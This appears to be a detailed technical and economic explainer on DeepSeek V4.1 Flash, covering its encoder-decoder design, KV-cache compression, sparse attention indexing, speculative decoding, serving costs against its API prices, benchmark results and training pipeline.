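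*Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared CED with an ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, at three sizes between 90 and 340 million parameters. Each model had 12 layers, but CED ran prompt tokens through only 6 of them. CED predicted text slightly better at all three sizes, measured in bits per byte, where lower is better. At 150 million parameters it scored 0.8716, compared with 0.8747 for the ordinary model, while storing a sixth as much long-range state. With about five times as much training, the lead almost disappeared (0.8401 compared with 0.8406). CED also had about 3 per cent more parameters, so these results are best read as a tie.

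CED did worse than the ordinary model on a test of exact recall, in which the second half of a text repeated the first 1,024 tokens. To predict the copy, a model has to find the original passage through long-range attention. CED was 0.106 bits per byte worse at 90 million parameters and 0.014 worse at 150 million. At 340 million, the differences between all the models in the test were small. The weakness may therefore disappear in large models, but the tested models read at most 2,048 tokens at a time, about one five-hundredth of V4.1 Flash's context.

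The paper is mainly about looping, which means running the same layers several times to get more computation out of the same parameters. Repeating four encoder layers eight times improved predictions considerably. Repeating four decoder layers eight times achieved only 16 to 40 per cent of that improvement, depending on the model's size. Leng and colleagues think this is because the decoder's long-range keys and values are already fixed, so extra rounds can only read them again. But looping the encoder undoes CED's saving, because each prompt token then takes 34 steps instead of 6.

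Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Looped Transformers*, looped only the decoder instead. At four model sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, this worked better than looping the whole model. At the largest size, average accuracy on seven common-sense tests rose from 49.58 to 50.85 per cent. However, in every round their decoder layers compute keys and values for the full text, in addition to using those from the encoder. The prompt therefore has to go through the decoder too, and can't stop early as it does in CED.

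To test CED separately from the features that usually accompany it, Tirmazi started with an ordinary transformer and changed one feature at a time. He trained the resulting four models, each with about 14 million parameters, to generate rooms in a video game, and tested whether they could reproduce a room when the player returned to it. Taking the upper layers' keys and values from the middle layer, as CED does, did not reduce recall of rooms visited 32 to 63 moves earlier. Limiting the lower layers to a sliding window reduced recall in two of three training runs, and sharing one set of keys and values among all the upper layers reduced it further.

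V4.1 Flash has long-range attention in its encoder but shares keys and values in its decoder, so it doesn't exactly match any of the four models. The CED models that Leng and colleagues trained also share keys and values, which may be why they did worse at copying.

CED alone does not shrink the KV cache. If every decoder layer has its own weights, as DeepSeek's general rule allows, every layer also stores its own keys and values for each token, as in an ordinary transformer. In Tirmazi's comparison, the ordinary model and the plain CED model each stored 16 lists of numbers per token, while the YOCO-style model stored only 2 because its layers share one set of keys and values.

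## How does it reduce the memory needed for each token?

V4.1 Flash stores 890 bytes of long-range state for each token of context, about a quarter of what V4 Flash stores. The saving comes from Compressed Sparse Attention 2 (CSA2), the model's attention method, and from a storage format that uses four bits per number, rather than from CED alone.

This state takes up HBM for as long as the model is working on a session. *DeepSeek-V4* uses a common cache layout as its baseline. In every layer, each token has eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers each, at two bytes per number. That makes 4,096 bytes per token in each layer, or about 164,000 bytes per token over 40 layers. A session of a million tokens would need 164 GB, more than the 141 GB of HBM on an Nvidia H200 chip. V4.1 Flash needs 0.89 GB for the same session.

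*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes three ways to shrink a cache: make each entry smaller, store fewer entries for the same text, and share entries across several layers. The model uses all three, and their savings multiply.

### Smaller entries

Each attention layer in V4.1 Flash has 64 heads, which search the earlier tokens in parallel. Each head has its own query, a list of numbers that it compares with the stored keys. Commonly, the heads form eight groups, each with its own keys and values. In V4.1 Flash, as in V4, all 64 heads share one list of 512 numbers, called an entry, which serves as both key and value.

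V4 stored most of these numbers in eight bits each, and the 64 that carry information about a token's position in sixteen bits each. V4.1 Flash stores each of the 512 numbers in four bits. Its four-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives, so each group of 16 numbers also has a scale, an eight-bit number that multiplies the whole group. If the largest number in a group is 3, a scale of 0.5 lets the group hold 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 and their negatives. The format would round 0.6 to 0.5 and 2.6 to 3.

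DeepSeek based the format on Nvidia's NVFP4 but left out a second scale that NVFP4 uses to extend its range. Even without it, the format can represent numbers up to 2,688. The model normalises its entries, so no number in them can exceed about 22.6 (the square root of 512). The largest DeepSeek saw in training was around 10.

Storing the numbers in four bits saves memory but doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic, because the chip converts them back to a more precise format before using them. DeepSeek simulated the rounding during post-training so that the model could adapt to it, and reports "only marginal performance degradation". The entries for the sliding window stay in eight bits because they are more sensitive to rounding.

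### Fewer entries for the same text

In the encoder, the model merges the entries of every two neighbouring tokens into one. It computes a weight *Z* for each token along with the entry *C*, as described in the previous section. *DeepSeek-V4* gives a longer formula for merging, in which neighbouring groups of tokens overlap. CSA2 drops the overlap, which for a pair of tokens leaves

*C*(pair) = *w* × *C*(1) + (1 − *w*) × *C*(2), with *w* = exp(*Z*(1)) / (exp(*Z*(1)) + exp(*Z*(2)))

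The model does this separately for each of the 512 numbers, so a merged entry can take some of its numbers mostly from the first token and others mostly from the second. The decoder stores one entry per token, without merging.

V4 merged tokens much more heavily. About half of its long-range layers merged four tokens into each entry, and the other half merged 128. The 128-token layers had so few entries that the model could read all of them, which gave it a coarse view of the whole context. V4.1 Flash has no such layers. Its entries preserve more detail, but it reads only a small selection of them at a time.

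### Entries shared between layers

Most of the saving comes from sharing. Of the 38 layers with long-range attention, only four store entries. DeepSeek assigns each layer one of three modes:

- In **Full** mode, a layer computes and stores its own entries and searches them for the ones most relevant to the current token.
- In **Reindex** mode, it uses the entries of an earlier layer but searches them again with its own query.
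- In **Reuse** mode, it uses both the entries and the search results of earlier layers.

In every mode, each layer still computes its own sliding window and its own query for reading the entries, so two layers can draw different information from the same entries.

| Layers | Mode | Long-range entries stored | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Sliding window only | None | None |
| 3, 9, 15 | Full | One per two tokens | Whole context |
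| 4–8, 10–14, 16–20 | Reuse | None | None |
| 21 | Full | One per token | Whole context |
| 25, 29, 33, 37 | Reindex | None | Up to 16,384 positions |
| 22–24, 26–28, 30–32, 34–36, 38–40 | Reuse | None | None |

vLLM's guide lists the four storing layers as 2, 8, 14 and 20 because it counts from zero.

Reindex mode lets the decoder change its selection every four layers while storing only one set of entries. An earlier method called YOIO shares one set of search results across the whole network, which DeepSeek says limits performance. Sharing only the search results would not reduce the storage needed for the entries themselves.

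### One decoder query in a million-token session

Suppose an agent's record is one million tokens long and the model is writing the next token. The new token has already passed through the encoder, where layers 3, 9 and 15 each searched 500,000 merged entries.

At layer 21, a small component called the indexer gives each of the million decoder entries a score. It compares a query with the entry's index key, a list of 128 numbers that the model derives from the entry. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the score of entry *s* for token *t* as

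*I*(*t*, *s*) = Σ *w*(*t*, *h*) × max(0, *q*(*t*, *h*) · *k*(*s*))

Here *k*(*s*) is the index key, *q*(*t*, *h*) is the query of the indexer's head *h*, and the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results. The weights *w*(*t*, *h*) set how much each head counts for this token. V4.1 Flash's indexer has 32 heads, half as many as V4 Flash's.

Layer 21 uses these scores to select the 512 highest-scoring entries to read and to build a list of candidates for later layers. To build the list, it divides the context into 125,000 blocks of eight neighbouring positions and gives each block the score of its best position. It keeps the best 2,048 blocks, which contain 16,384 positions. A single relevant token is therefore enough to bring in its seven neighbours.

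Layers 22 to 24 read the same 512 entries as layer 21. Layer 25 scores only the 16,384 candidates with its own query and picks its own 512, which layers 26 to 28 also read. Layers 29, 33 and 37 do the same for the layers that follow them. DeepSeek calls this the Hierarchical Sparse Indexer. Every layer also reads its window of 128 recent tokens, so it reads at most 640 entries in all.

If all 38 layers each searched the whole context, writing one token would require computing 29 million scores. Reusing search results reduces this to 6.5 million, and using the candidate list reduces it further to about 2.57 million. Most of the remaining work is in the four Full layers, whose searches still grow with the context, while the other parts hardly grow. DeepSeek calculates that the total computation per output token rises by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million.

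The model also reads much less than it stores. By the same count, it reads about 175 MB of index keys and 6 MB of long-range entries, out of 890 MB, to write this token. The rest has to stay in HBM because the model may need other entries for the next token.

If layer 21 gives a passage a low score, the passage is left off the candidate list and none of the later decoder layers can find it, even if it would have matched their queries. The encoder searches separately and may still have picked it up. DeepSeek did at least train the later indexers with this restriction during post-training. The problem can't arise in contexts of up to 16,384 tokens, because the list covers everything. At 98,000 tokens, the average input in DeepSeek's December speed figures, the list covers about a sixth of the context.

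### The sum behind the 890 bytes

DeepSeek reports a total of 890 bytes, and the sum below reconstructs it from the model's settings. Leng and colleagues use the same breakdown in their cost model.

| Part of an entry | Calculation | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Main entry, values | 512 × 4 bits | 256 |
| Main entry, scales | one byte per 16 values | 32 |
| Index key, values | 128 × 4 bits | 64 |
| Index key, scales | one byte per 32 values | 4 |
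| Total | | 356 |

The three encoder layers in Full mode store half an entry per token each, and layer 21 stores one. The total is therefore

(3 × ½ + 1) × 356 = 2.5 × 356 = 890 bytes per token

A similar calculation for V4 Flash gives about 3,510 bytes per token. It has 41 long-range layers of two alternating types. If 21 layers merge four tokens and 20 merge 128, the model stores about 5.4 entries per token, most of which take 652 bytes each, including their index keys. The total is 3.95 times that of V4.1 Flash, which supports DeepSeek's claim of "roughly 1/4". V4.1 Flash stores less than half as many entries per token, and each takes a little over half the space.

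Undoing one change at a time shows how much each contributes:

| Design | Bytes per token |
|---|---|
| V4.1 Flash | 890 |
| Without merging in the encoder | 1,424 |
| With V4's format for the main entries | 1,630 |
| Without sharing between layers | 10,324 |

Without sharing, V4.1 Flash would need almost three times as much memory per token as V4 Flash, because it merges so little. Sharing saves enough memory for the model to keep the extra detail.

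### How many sessions fit in 100 GB?

A million tokens take 0.89 GB of memory on V4.1 Flash and four times as much, about 3.6 GB, on V4 Flash. With 100 GB of HBM set aside for long-range state, V4.1 Flash can hold 112 sessions of that length, compared with 28 for V4 Flash. The last column of this table uses the 1,630 bytes per token that Leng and colleagues found in SGLang, the serving program they tested.

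| Tokens per session | V4 Flash | V4.1 Flash | V4.1 Flash in SGLang |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 28 | 112 | 61 |
| 98,000 | 286 | 1,146 | 626 |
| 30,000 | 936 | 3,745 | 2,044 |

The version of SGLang that Leng and colleagues used kept the main entries in V4's larger format and stored only the index keys in four bits. This setup provides a bit more than half of the promised capacity. vLLM's guide also sets the cache to an eight-bit format on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

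The table leaves out the sliding windows, whose size doesn't depend on the length of the session. At 128 tokens in each of 40 layers, they should take about 3 MB, as much as the long-range state of 3,400 tokens. SGLang reserved room for 768 tokens per layer, which came to 17.94 MB per session. In a short chat, the windows therefore take more memory than everything CSA2 stores. In *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: Why Its Encoder, Engram and KV Cache Matter*, HelixML (2026), a company that runs models on its own servers, lists other memory that the 890 bytes leave out, including the overhead of allocating memory, the intermediate results of the computation, and any copies the serving program makes.

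Such copies seem to greatly reduce the number of sessions a server can hold. Leng and colleagues fitted 23 sessions of a million tokens each on a server with eight H200 chips. The server has 1,128 GB of HBM, of which the model's weights take up 511 GB. At 0.89 GB per session, the rest would hold nearly 700 sessions. The larger format explains part of the gap, and most of the remainder is probably due to each chip keeping a full copy of the cache. vLLM's figures for four H200 chips also suggest this. Each chip has about 41 GB free for the cache, and the server holds about 20 million tokens. That is roughly 2,000 bytes per token if every chip holds the whole cache, but more than 8,000 if the chips split it.

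Sharing between layers saved a lot of memory in the same tests. Leng and colleagues also ran a variant of V4.1 Flash in which each of the 38 long-range layers stored its own entries. On the eight H200 chips, the variant had room for one session of a million tokens, compared with 23 for the normal design. On four of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, it had room for 3 sessions of 128,000 tokens, compared with 38. When running that many sessions on the GB200 chips, the variant wrote 117 tokens per second per chip and the normal design wrote 780, mostly because a chip works more efficiently when it serves many sessions at once. The GB200 tests used random weights, which are enough to measure memory and speed but not the quality of answers.

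### Why the stored copy shrinks to an eighth

The persistent cache shrinks more than the cache in HBM. DeepSeek says the persistent cache is about an eighth the size of V4 Flash's for the same workload. The extra saving comes entirely from the window state, which DeepSeek no longer stores in the persistent cache.

Window state took up nearly half of V4's persistent cache. The rest, the long-range state, shrinks to a quarter, as it does in HBM. If the old cache was split evenly, the new one is

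½ × ¼ = ⅛

of the old size. With window state at 45 per cent, the result would be about 1/7.3.

V4's windows took up a lot of space for only 128 tokens because the model didn't merge window entries and every layer had its own. If each entry took 584 bytes, like V4's other main entries, the window state at a single point in a session came to 43 × 128 × 584 bytes, or about 3.2 MB. That is as much as V4 Flash's long-range state for 900 tokens. DeepSeek saved the windows twice per call, for a total of 6.4 MB. A call that added 2,000 tokens to the record added about 7 MB of long-range state, so the windows made up 48 per cent of what DeepSeek stored for it.

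The saving is smaller for longer calls. The coding agent described earlier adds 4,500 tokens per call, so its windows would have made up only 29 per cent of each call's storage. After 50 calls, its stored state would take up about 1.17 GB on V4 Flash and 0.21 GB on V4.1 Flash, which is between a sixth and a fifth as much. DeepSeek's figure of an eighth probably reflects customers whose calls are shorter on average.

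Under V4, both kinds of state usually lasted more than 72 hours. Now only the long-range state lasts that long, with a guaranteed minimum of 72 hours. The window state lasts minutes, after which the servers rebuild it by bounded replay.

These retention times apply to DeepSeek's own service. Companies that run the model themselves have to set up their own storage, which vLLM has supported for V4.1 Flash since version 0.31.0. Its developers reloaded cached state three times from ordinary memory and three times from disk after restarting the server. In all six cases, the model gave the same reasoning and response as without the cache. The test used a context limit of 16,384 tokens, so it doesn't cover the very long sessions where the cache matters most.

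### The weights take more memory than before

None of these savings apply to the model's weights, and V4.1 Flash has far more weights than V4 Flash. The full download is 511 GB, as large as the long-range state of 574 million-token sessions. vLLM's guide concludes that "weights and batch size, not cache, set the capacity limit".

Engram can stay in ordinary memory, but the 268 billion backbone parameters that V4.1 Flash adds to V4 Flash normally need HBM. At four bits each, they take about 134 GB. V4.1 Flash uses 2.67 GB less than V4 Flash for a million-token session, so a server would need to hold about 50 such sessions at once before V4.1 Flash used less HBM overall. With sessions of 98,000 tokens, it would need to hold more than 500. If each of eight chips keeps its own copy of the cache, the saving is eight times as large, and six or seven sessions of a million tokens are enough.

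For a single user, V4.1 Flash therefore takes more memory than V4 Flash at any context length. According to vLLM, a workstation with one GB300 chip (252 GB of HBM) has room in its cache for only 3.09 million tokens, or about three full sessions, even with Engram and 60 GiB of the experts moved to ordinary memory.

### Can the model still find things in a long context?

DeepSeek lists "potential selection errors in CSA2", in which the model would miss relevant information in its cache, among the possible causes of worse results in cases it hasn't tested. It plans more stress tests of retrieval over long contexts.

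DeepSeek compared its models on LongBench-V2, a set of questions about long texts. V4.1 Flash scored 45.2 per cent, V4 Flash 44.7 and V4 Pro 51.5. V4.1 Flash therefore did no worse than V4 Flash despite its smaller cache, but it also has almost twice as many parameters and more training data, which should have helped. On many of the other tests, V4.1 Flash came close to V4 Pro or beat it. Its deficit of 6.3 points on long texts is one of the larger ones, though it trailed V4 Pro by more on a test of factual knowledge.

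These scores are for the base models. DeepSeek added the four-bit main entries and the candidate list later, during post-training, so the LongBench-V2 result reflects sharing and merging but not those two changes. The finished model's coding-agent scores do reflect them, and DeepSeek ran most of those tests with a context of one million tokens. But an agent can pass many tasks without needing a detail from far back in its record, and it can often reopen a file if it has lost track of the contents.

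Leng and colleagues provide some independent evidence on sharing from the small models they trained to study CED. They measured how well models with about 150 million parameters predicted long documents. The CED model stored two sets of long-range entries, while the ordinary model stored twelve. The CED model still predicted the text slightly better, and its lead was about the same with 1,000 to 2,000 tokens of context (0.0063 bits per byte) as with 128 to 255 (0.0059). A third model had no long-range attention in its lower half, and its lead shrank from 0.0094 with the shorter context to 0.0026 with the longer one. Storing far fewer sets of entries therefore did no visible harm at these lengths, as long as one set was in the encoder. However, these small models read all their stored entries, whereas V4.1 Flash selects only 512 in each search.

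## Do the prices cover the cost of serving the model?

The prices probably cover the cost of the chips, at least for a company that owns recent ones and keeps them busy. DeepSeek doesn't publish accounts, so it is unknown whether the prices also cover its research, free users and idle hardware.

CED and CSA2 mainly reduce the cost of reading prompts and keeping them in memory. Output tokens are still the most expensive, and V4.1 Flash has other features that reduce their cost.

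### DSpark drafts five tokens at a time

A language model normally needs a full pass through its layers for every token it writes. When few customers share a chip, it spends most of each pass fetching weights from memory, so checking several tokens in one pass takes little longer than producing one. DSpark is a small extra network that drafts the next five tokens for the main model to check together, a technique called speculative decoding.

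According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the drafter has three layers and attends only to the last 128 tokens. In one pass, it guesses a token for each of the five positions, and a lightweight component then adjusts the guesses so they fit together. Another component estimates how likely the main model is to accept each guess. The main model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects and supplies the next token itself. With the standard acceptance rule, drafting changes the speed of the output but not its quality.

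If *p*(*i*) is the chance that the main model accepts draft *i* after accepting all the earlier ones, the average number of tokens per pass is

1 + *p*(1) + *p*(1)*p*(2) + … + *p*(1)*p*(2)*p*(3)*p*(4)*p*(5)

With made-up chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, this comes to 3.58 tokens. Checking only the first three drafts would give 3.12. Checking the last two adds almost nothing to the serving cost when the server is quiet, but takes chip time from other customers when it is busy. DeepSeek's scheduler therefore chooses how many drafts to check based on their chances and the current load.

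SGLang's *DeepSeek-V4.1*, a guide to running the model, says that the gain from DSpark depends on the task. The main model accepts the most drafts in maths and code, fewer in open-ended chat and fewer still in agent sessions, the use DeepSeek built it for. SGLang's settings for maximum throughput turn DSpark off, because drafting takes more time than it saves when there are many simultaneous requests. DSpark therefore reduces the cost of fast answers more than it reduces the minimum cost of a token.

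### Engram uses cheaper memory

Each of the two tables in Engram, the model's lookup memory, has 24 parts: eight for phrases of two tokens, eight for three and eight for four. Each part has about 16 million rows of 256 numbers, which gives

2 × 24 × 16 million × 256 ≈ 197 billion

A formula called a hash turns the tokens into a row number in each part. Two different phrases can get the same row in one part, but the parts differ slightly in size, so the phrases are unlikely to share a row in all eight. The model also compares each row it retrieves with the context and can give little weight to one that doesn't fit.

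For each token, the model reads 48 rows, or about 12 kilobytes, from tables that take up 203 GB. The row numbers depend only on the text, so a server can fetch the rows from ordinary memory while the chip is working on the first layer. It can't fetch the experts early, because the router picks them only when the token reaches their layer.

LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026) reports that in tests on four GB300 chips, moving the tables to ordinary memory made room for 36 per cent more KV cache at about the same output speed. Moving them also lets the model run on fewer chips. *Inference Serving Configurations*, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, lists a setup with only two B200 chips. Together they have less than 400 GB of HBM, too little to hold the full 511 GB of weights.

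### Long contexts need little extra computation

DeepSeek calculates that writing a token takes only 25% more computation with a million tokens of context than with 4,000, counting an eight-bit operation as half a sixteen-bit one and a four-bit operation as a quarter. This small increase makes it easier to charge the same output rate at any context length. If computation rose steeply with context, a single rate would make customers with short chats subsidize those running agents with long contexts.

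Long sessions still cost more to serve because fewer fit in memory at once. The four GB200 chips that Leng and colleagues tested could hold 604 sessions of 8,000 tokens, but only 38 of 128,000 tokens.

### Low cost or deliberate underpricing?

DeepSeek's prices may be low because the model is cheap to run. Its design saves the most on input, both cached and new, which makes up nearly all of an agent's tokens. DeepSeek gives its largest discount on cached input, which takes the least computation to process. The weights are public, so other companies can host the model too. If DeepSeek sold far below cost, they could not come close to its prices without losing money.

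The other explanation is that DeepSeek accepts losses, or at least gives up profit, to win customers. It can afford to because it has the backing of a hedge fund and new money from Tencent. A competitor that depends on API income could not do so for long. DeepSeek raised its Flash prices in August and cut them again less than a month later, when it had a new model to promote. It also charges far less than its competitors for cache hits.

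Both explanations can be partly true, since a model can be cheap to run and still be sold at a lower margin than normal.

### What another host charges

DeepInfra, an American company that runs open-weight models, offers V4.1 Flash at three service levels. Priority requests cost 1.5 times the standard rate, and "flex" requests 0.8 times. The table applies these per-million-token rates to the 100-call agent session from the section on prices.

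| | Cache hit | Cache miss | Output | Bill for 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, off-peak | $0.003 | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.15 |
| DeepSeek, peak | $0.006 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.30 |
| DeepInfra, flex | $0.048 | $0.24 | $0.96 | $1.10 |
| DeepInfra, standard | $0.06 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $1.38 |
| DeepInfra, priority | $0.09 | $0.45 | $1.80 | $2.07 |

DeepInfra's standard rates for new input and output match DeepSeek's peak rates. These are list prices with no end date, so they are better evidence of cost than the $0.03 and $0.20 rates that appeared on OpenRouter in November and were gone two days later. Those were probably one host's promotion. But DeepInfra recently raised $107 million from investors, so it may be selling at a loss too.

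DeepInfra charges 20 times DeepSeek's off-peak rate for cache hits, but this is weak evidence that DeepSeek underprices them. Leng and colleagues found that a cache hit in SGLang takes only about 1 per cent of the computation of a new token. DeepSeek charges 2 per cent of its new-input rate for a hit, and DeepInfra charges 20 per cent of its own.

The 1 per cent figure is for state that is already in HBM. Keeping it on an SSD between calls adds a small cost. The agent session stores about 0.3 GB and brings in $0.06 from cache hits, or about $0.20 per gigabyte. If each session stays on the drive for 72 hours, a drive always full of such sessions would earn roughly $24 per gigabyte in a year, many times its purchase price per gigabyte. Many stored sessions never resume, which would lower this figure considerably, but it could fall a long way and still exceed the price of the drive.

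### Throughput and the price of a chip

Chips can be rented by the hour, so a host's costs can be estimated from how many tokens a chip produces. If a chip costs *R* dollars an hour and output sells for *P* dollars per million tokens, output alone pays for the chip at

*R* × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × *P*) tokens per second

At $3 an hour and DeepSeek's off-peak rate of $0.60, the chip has to generate about 1,390 tokens per second to cover its rental. Actual rental prices are higher than $3. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026) gives average prices from four cloud providers in July. The H200 and B300 prices come from Spheron, the former from its *Deploy DeepSeek V4-Flash on GPU Cloud*. Owning chips costs much less than renting them. The last row is an estimate for a very large cloud company from *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* by SemiAnalysis, a research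 company that follows the chip industry.

| Chip | Cost per hour | Output tokens per second needed |
|---|---|---|
| B200, rented | $7.80 | 3,611 |
| B300, rented | $5.84 | 2,704 |
| H200, rented | $5.51 | 2,551 |
| MI355X, rented | $4.71 | 2,181 |
| GB200, owned | $1.86 | 861 |

Leng and colleagues measured 888 output tokens per second per GB200 chip, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. At the off-peak price of $0.60 per million tokens, the output brings in $1.92 an hour, just enough to cover the hourly cost of a chip the host owns. Each output token also comes with eight new input tokens, which add $3.84 an hour. Total revenue per chip is $5.75 an hour off-peak and $11.51 at peak. Even the off-peak revenue is three times the hourly cost of an owned chip. A company renting at $7.80 an hour, the B200 price and the closest one available for a GB200, covers its costs only during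 peak hours.

An agent session has a different mix of tokens, so the costs of new input, cached input and output are calculated separately. Leng and colleagues found that four GB200 chips take 18.8 microseconds to read a new token. Reading a million new tokens therefore takes 75 chip-seconds, which costs 3.9 cents at $1.86 per chip-hour. In the table, a cached token is assumed to cost 1 per cent as much as a new one, and the output cost is based on their measurement of 780 output tokens per second per chip for sessions of 128,000 tokens.

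| Per million tokens | Cost to an owner | Cost to a renter | Price, off-peak | Price, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache hit | $0.0004 | $0.0016 | $0.003 | $0.006 |
| New input | $0.039 | $0.16 | $0.15 | $0.30 |
| Output | $0.66 | $2.78 | $0.60 | $1.20 |
| *Whole session of 100 calls* | *$0.08* | *$0.34* | *$0.15* | *$0.30* |

On these figures, an owner would keep almost half of the off-peak income from the session, while a renter would lose money at any hour. Relative to cost, the margin is widest on cached input, although its price looks the least plausible, and narrowest on output. The true cost of output is probably lower, because these tests used random weights, which ran 15 to 36 per cent slower than the real ones. With real weights, an owner would pay between $0.42 and $0.56 per million output tokens.

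Serving the model costs more on older chips. By the same method, a million new input tokens cost the owner of H200 chips about 16 cents, slightly more than DeepSeek charges off-peak.

### Costs have fallen since September

Those tests used one server at a time and an early version of SGLang. SemiAnalysis regularly measures costs on AgentX, a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions. According to its *Agentic inference costs*, running V4.1 Flash in November cost a large cloud company $0.001 per million tokens on B300 and GB300 chips and $0.003 on AMD's MI355X, at 100 tokens per second per user. These figures are so low because they count cached tokens.

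Comparing these costs with DeepSeek's prices requires the same mix of tokens. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* gives a median input of 88,000 tokens and a median output of 413 for runs with V4 models, and SemiAnalysis puts the benchmark's cache hit rate above 95 per cent. With those medians, DeepSeek's off-peak rates bring in about 1.3 cents per million tokens at a 95 per cent hit rate and 0.9 cents at 98 per cent. The medians only approximate the real mix, but even the lower figure is nearly nine times the cost on a B300 and three times the cost on an MI355X.

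With a margin that large, a company that owns B300 chips could leave them idle four-fifths of the time and still cover their cost. A company renting them at Spheron's price would spend about 2.6 times as much as an owner and still cover its costs.

The margin was much smaller at launch. In September, SemiAnalysis measured costs between $0.004 and $0.015, depending on the chip, at only 50 tokens per second per user. By October, the cost at that speed on the GB300 had fallen from $0.006 to $0.002. The weights didn't shrink in that time, so the improvement presumably came from better software and settings. For example, SGLang left decoder replay off at launch but now turns it on by default in most supported setups. DeepSeek designed the model and its serving software together, so it probably had some of these gains from the start.

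In the September figures, Kimi K3's lowest chip cost was $0.038 per million tokens on a GB300, about ten times V4.1 Flash's $0.004 on a B300. At September prices and a 95 per cent hit rate, K3 brought in about 50 cents per million tokens, 38 times as much as V4.1 Flash off-peak. Moonshot therefore charged about 13 times the measured chip cost for K3, while DeepSeek charged about three times the cost for V4.1 Flash. Running costs account for a factor of about ten in the price gap, and the difference in markup accounts for the remaining factor of about four.

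None of these measurements are from DeepSeek's own servers. US export controls restrict which Nvidia chips Chinese companies can buy, and DeepSeek also runs the model on Huawei's Ascend chips, for which there is no comparable cost-per-token figure. DeepSeek's costs could be well above those of an American cloud company with B300s.

### DeepSeek's finances

DeepSeek has given a detailed account of its serving costs once, in March 2025. Over 24 hours, it used an average of about 1,800 Nvidia H800 chips to serve V3 and R1. At an assumed rental of $2 per chip-hour, the chips cost $87,072. If DeepSeek had billed every token at R1's prices, it would have earned $562,027, more than six times as much. It acknowledged that its real income was much lower, because V3 cost less than R1, the app and website were free, and customers got discounts at night. These figures show that DeepSeek could serve its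 earlier models cheaply, but its prices and models have since changed.

With Tencent's investment of about 10 billion yuan (roughly $1.5 billion), DeepSeek can afford to charge less than it costs to serve the model. If it lost 15 cents, the full off-peak price, on every 100-call session, the investment would cover the losses on 10 billion sessions. But DeepSeek also needs money for chips and for training larger models, so the investment is not evidence of how it sets its prices.

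There are also reports of a second funding round and plans for a stock market listing. A company preparing to list has reason to keep prices low to show fast growth, but also to raise them to show that its sales are profitable. A prospectus would normally include audited accounts. If these reported API income and the cost of serving customers separately, they would be better evidence than any of the estimates above.

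### Does peak pricing mean that capacity is scarce?

DeepSeek doubles its prices during Chinese working hours, which suggests that it is short of chips at those times. A company with plenty of spare capacity would have little reason to push customers towards the night, and one that only wanted to gain users would be unlikely to charge more when most of its domestic customers are at work. Weekends and public holidays are off-peak, so the shortage is probably limited to ordinary weekdays.

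DeepSeek might also charge more at peak simply because Chinese offices will pay the higher rate, while the lower rate attracts customers in America. The price schedule alone can't rule this out. DeepInfra charges more for priority requests at any hour, so DeepSeek isn't the only company that charges extra for scarce chip time.

Once DeepSeek has enough chips for its busiest hours, an off-peak request is worth serving if its price covers electricity and other running costs, even if it doesn't cover a full share of the chips' cost. An off-peak price below the average cost of a token would therefore be normal for a business with fixed capacity and wouldn't by itself show that DeepSeek was subsidising its customers.

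### Which explanation fits better?

DeepSeek's prices are low mainly because the model costs little to serve. In independent measurements, agent work cost much less to serve than DeepSeek charges, even at its off-peak rates. A host with no stake in DeepSeek's success also charges the same as DeepSeek's peak rates for new input and output. DeepSeek therefore probably doesn't lose money on each additional request, unless its chips are several times less efficient than the ones tested.

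The comparison with Kimi K3 suggests that DeepSeek also accepts a much smaller markup than at least one competitor. It may be trying to win customers, or it may need less income from each token. The available evidence doesn't show which is true. That depends on whether the markup covers research, training and free use, and DeepSeek has published none of those costs for V4.1 Flash.

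## How capable is V4.1 Flash?

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4.1 Flash is about level with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on everyday coding and office tasks, but well behind Opus 5 on expert science questions and the hardest agent work. It did less well in independent tests. Vals AI (2026), a company that tests language models, ranked it 15th of 56 at its release, although no open-weight model ranked higher. DeepSeek's October update, Flash-1017, raised some of the weakest scores.

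### How DeepSeek trained it

DeepSeek first trained the model to predict the next token in 45 trillion tokens of text and images. About seven eighths of this was text only. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the company filtered out poor machine translations and much of the text written by weaker models, because such text mostly rewords other documents. It also added newer code from open-source projects.

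V4 Flash accepted only text, apart from an experimental version in August. V4.1 Flash has a vision encoder, a smaller network that converts an image into tokens the main model can process along with text. DeepSeek first trained the encoder on about 47 billion captioned images, then trained the main model on images and text together from the start.

This stage produces a base model, which can continue a text but isn't yet good at following instructions or using tools. DeepSeek taught it those skills in three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates good examples. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. The last step, on-policy distillation, uses more than 40 teacher models, each strong in some field. V4.1 Flash writes an answer itself, and the training moves its prediction for each token closer to the teacher's.

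Reinforcement learning needs a very large number of tasks, each with a reliable way to check the result. People used to write most of these by hand, but DeepSeek now has AI agents build them. A coding task starts from a public GitHub project or from a session in which the model did badly for an employee or partner. The agents then work through these steps:

1. One agent checks that the project runs in an isolated container, picks a past version of the code as the starting point and designs a change to it, with tests. Some tests must fail before the change and pass after it. Others must pass both times, so that a solution can't break what already worked.
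2. Another agent builds the container and removes anything that would give away the solution.
3. Several agents attempt the task, and an inspector studies their attempts for errors in the task and for ways to cheat.
4. If the inspector finds a problem, a repair agent fixes it and the task goes back for another check.

For office work, DeepSeek built imitations of business software that accept the same inputs and return the same kinds of output as the real programs. It also recreated situations in which employees had reported the model failing.

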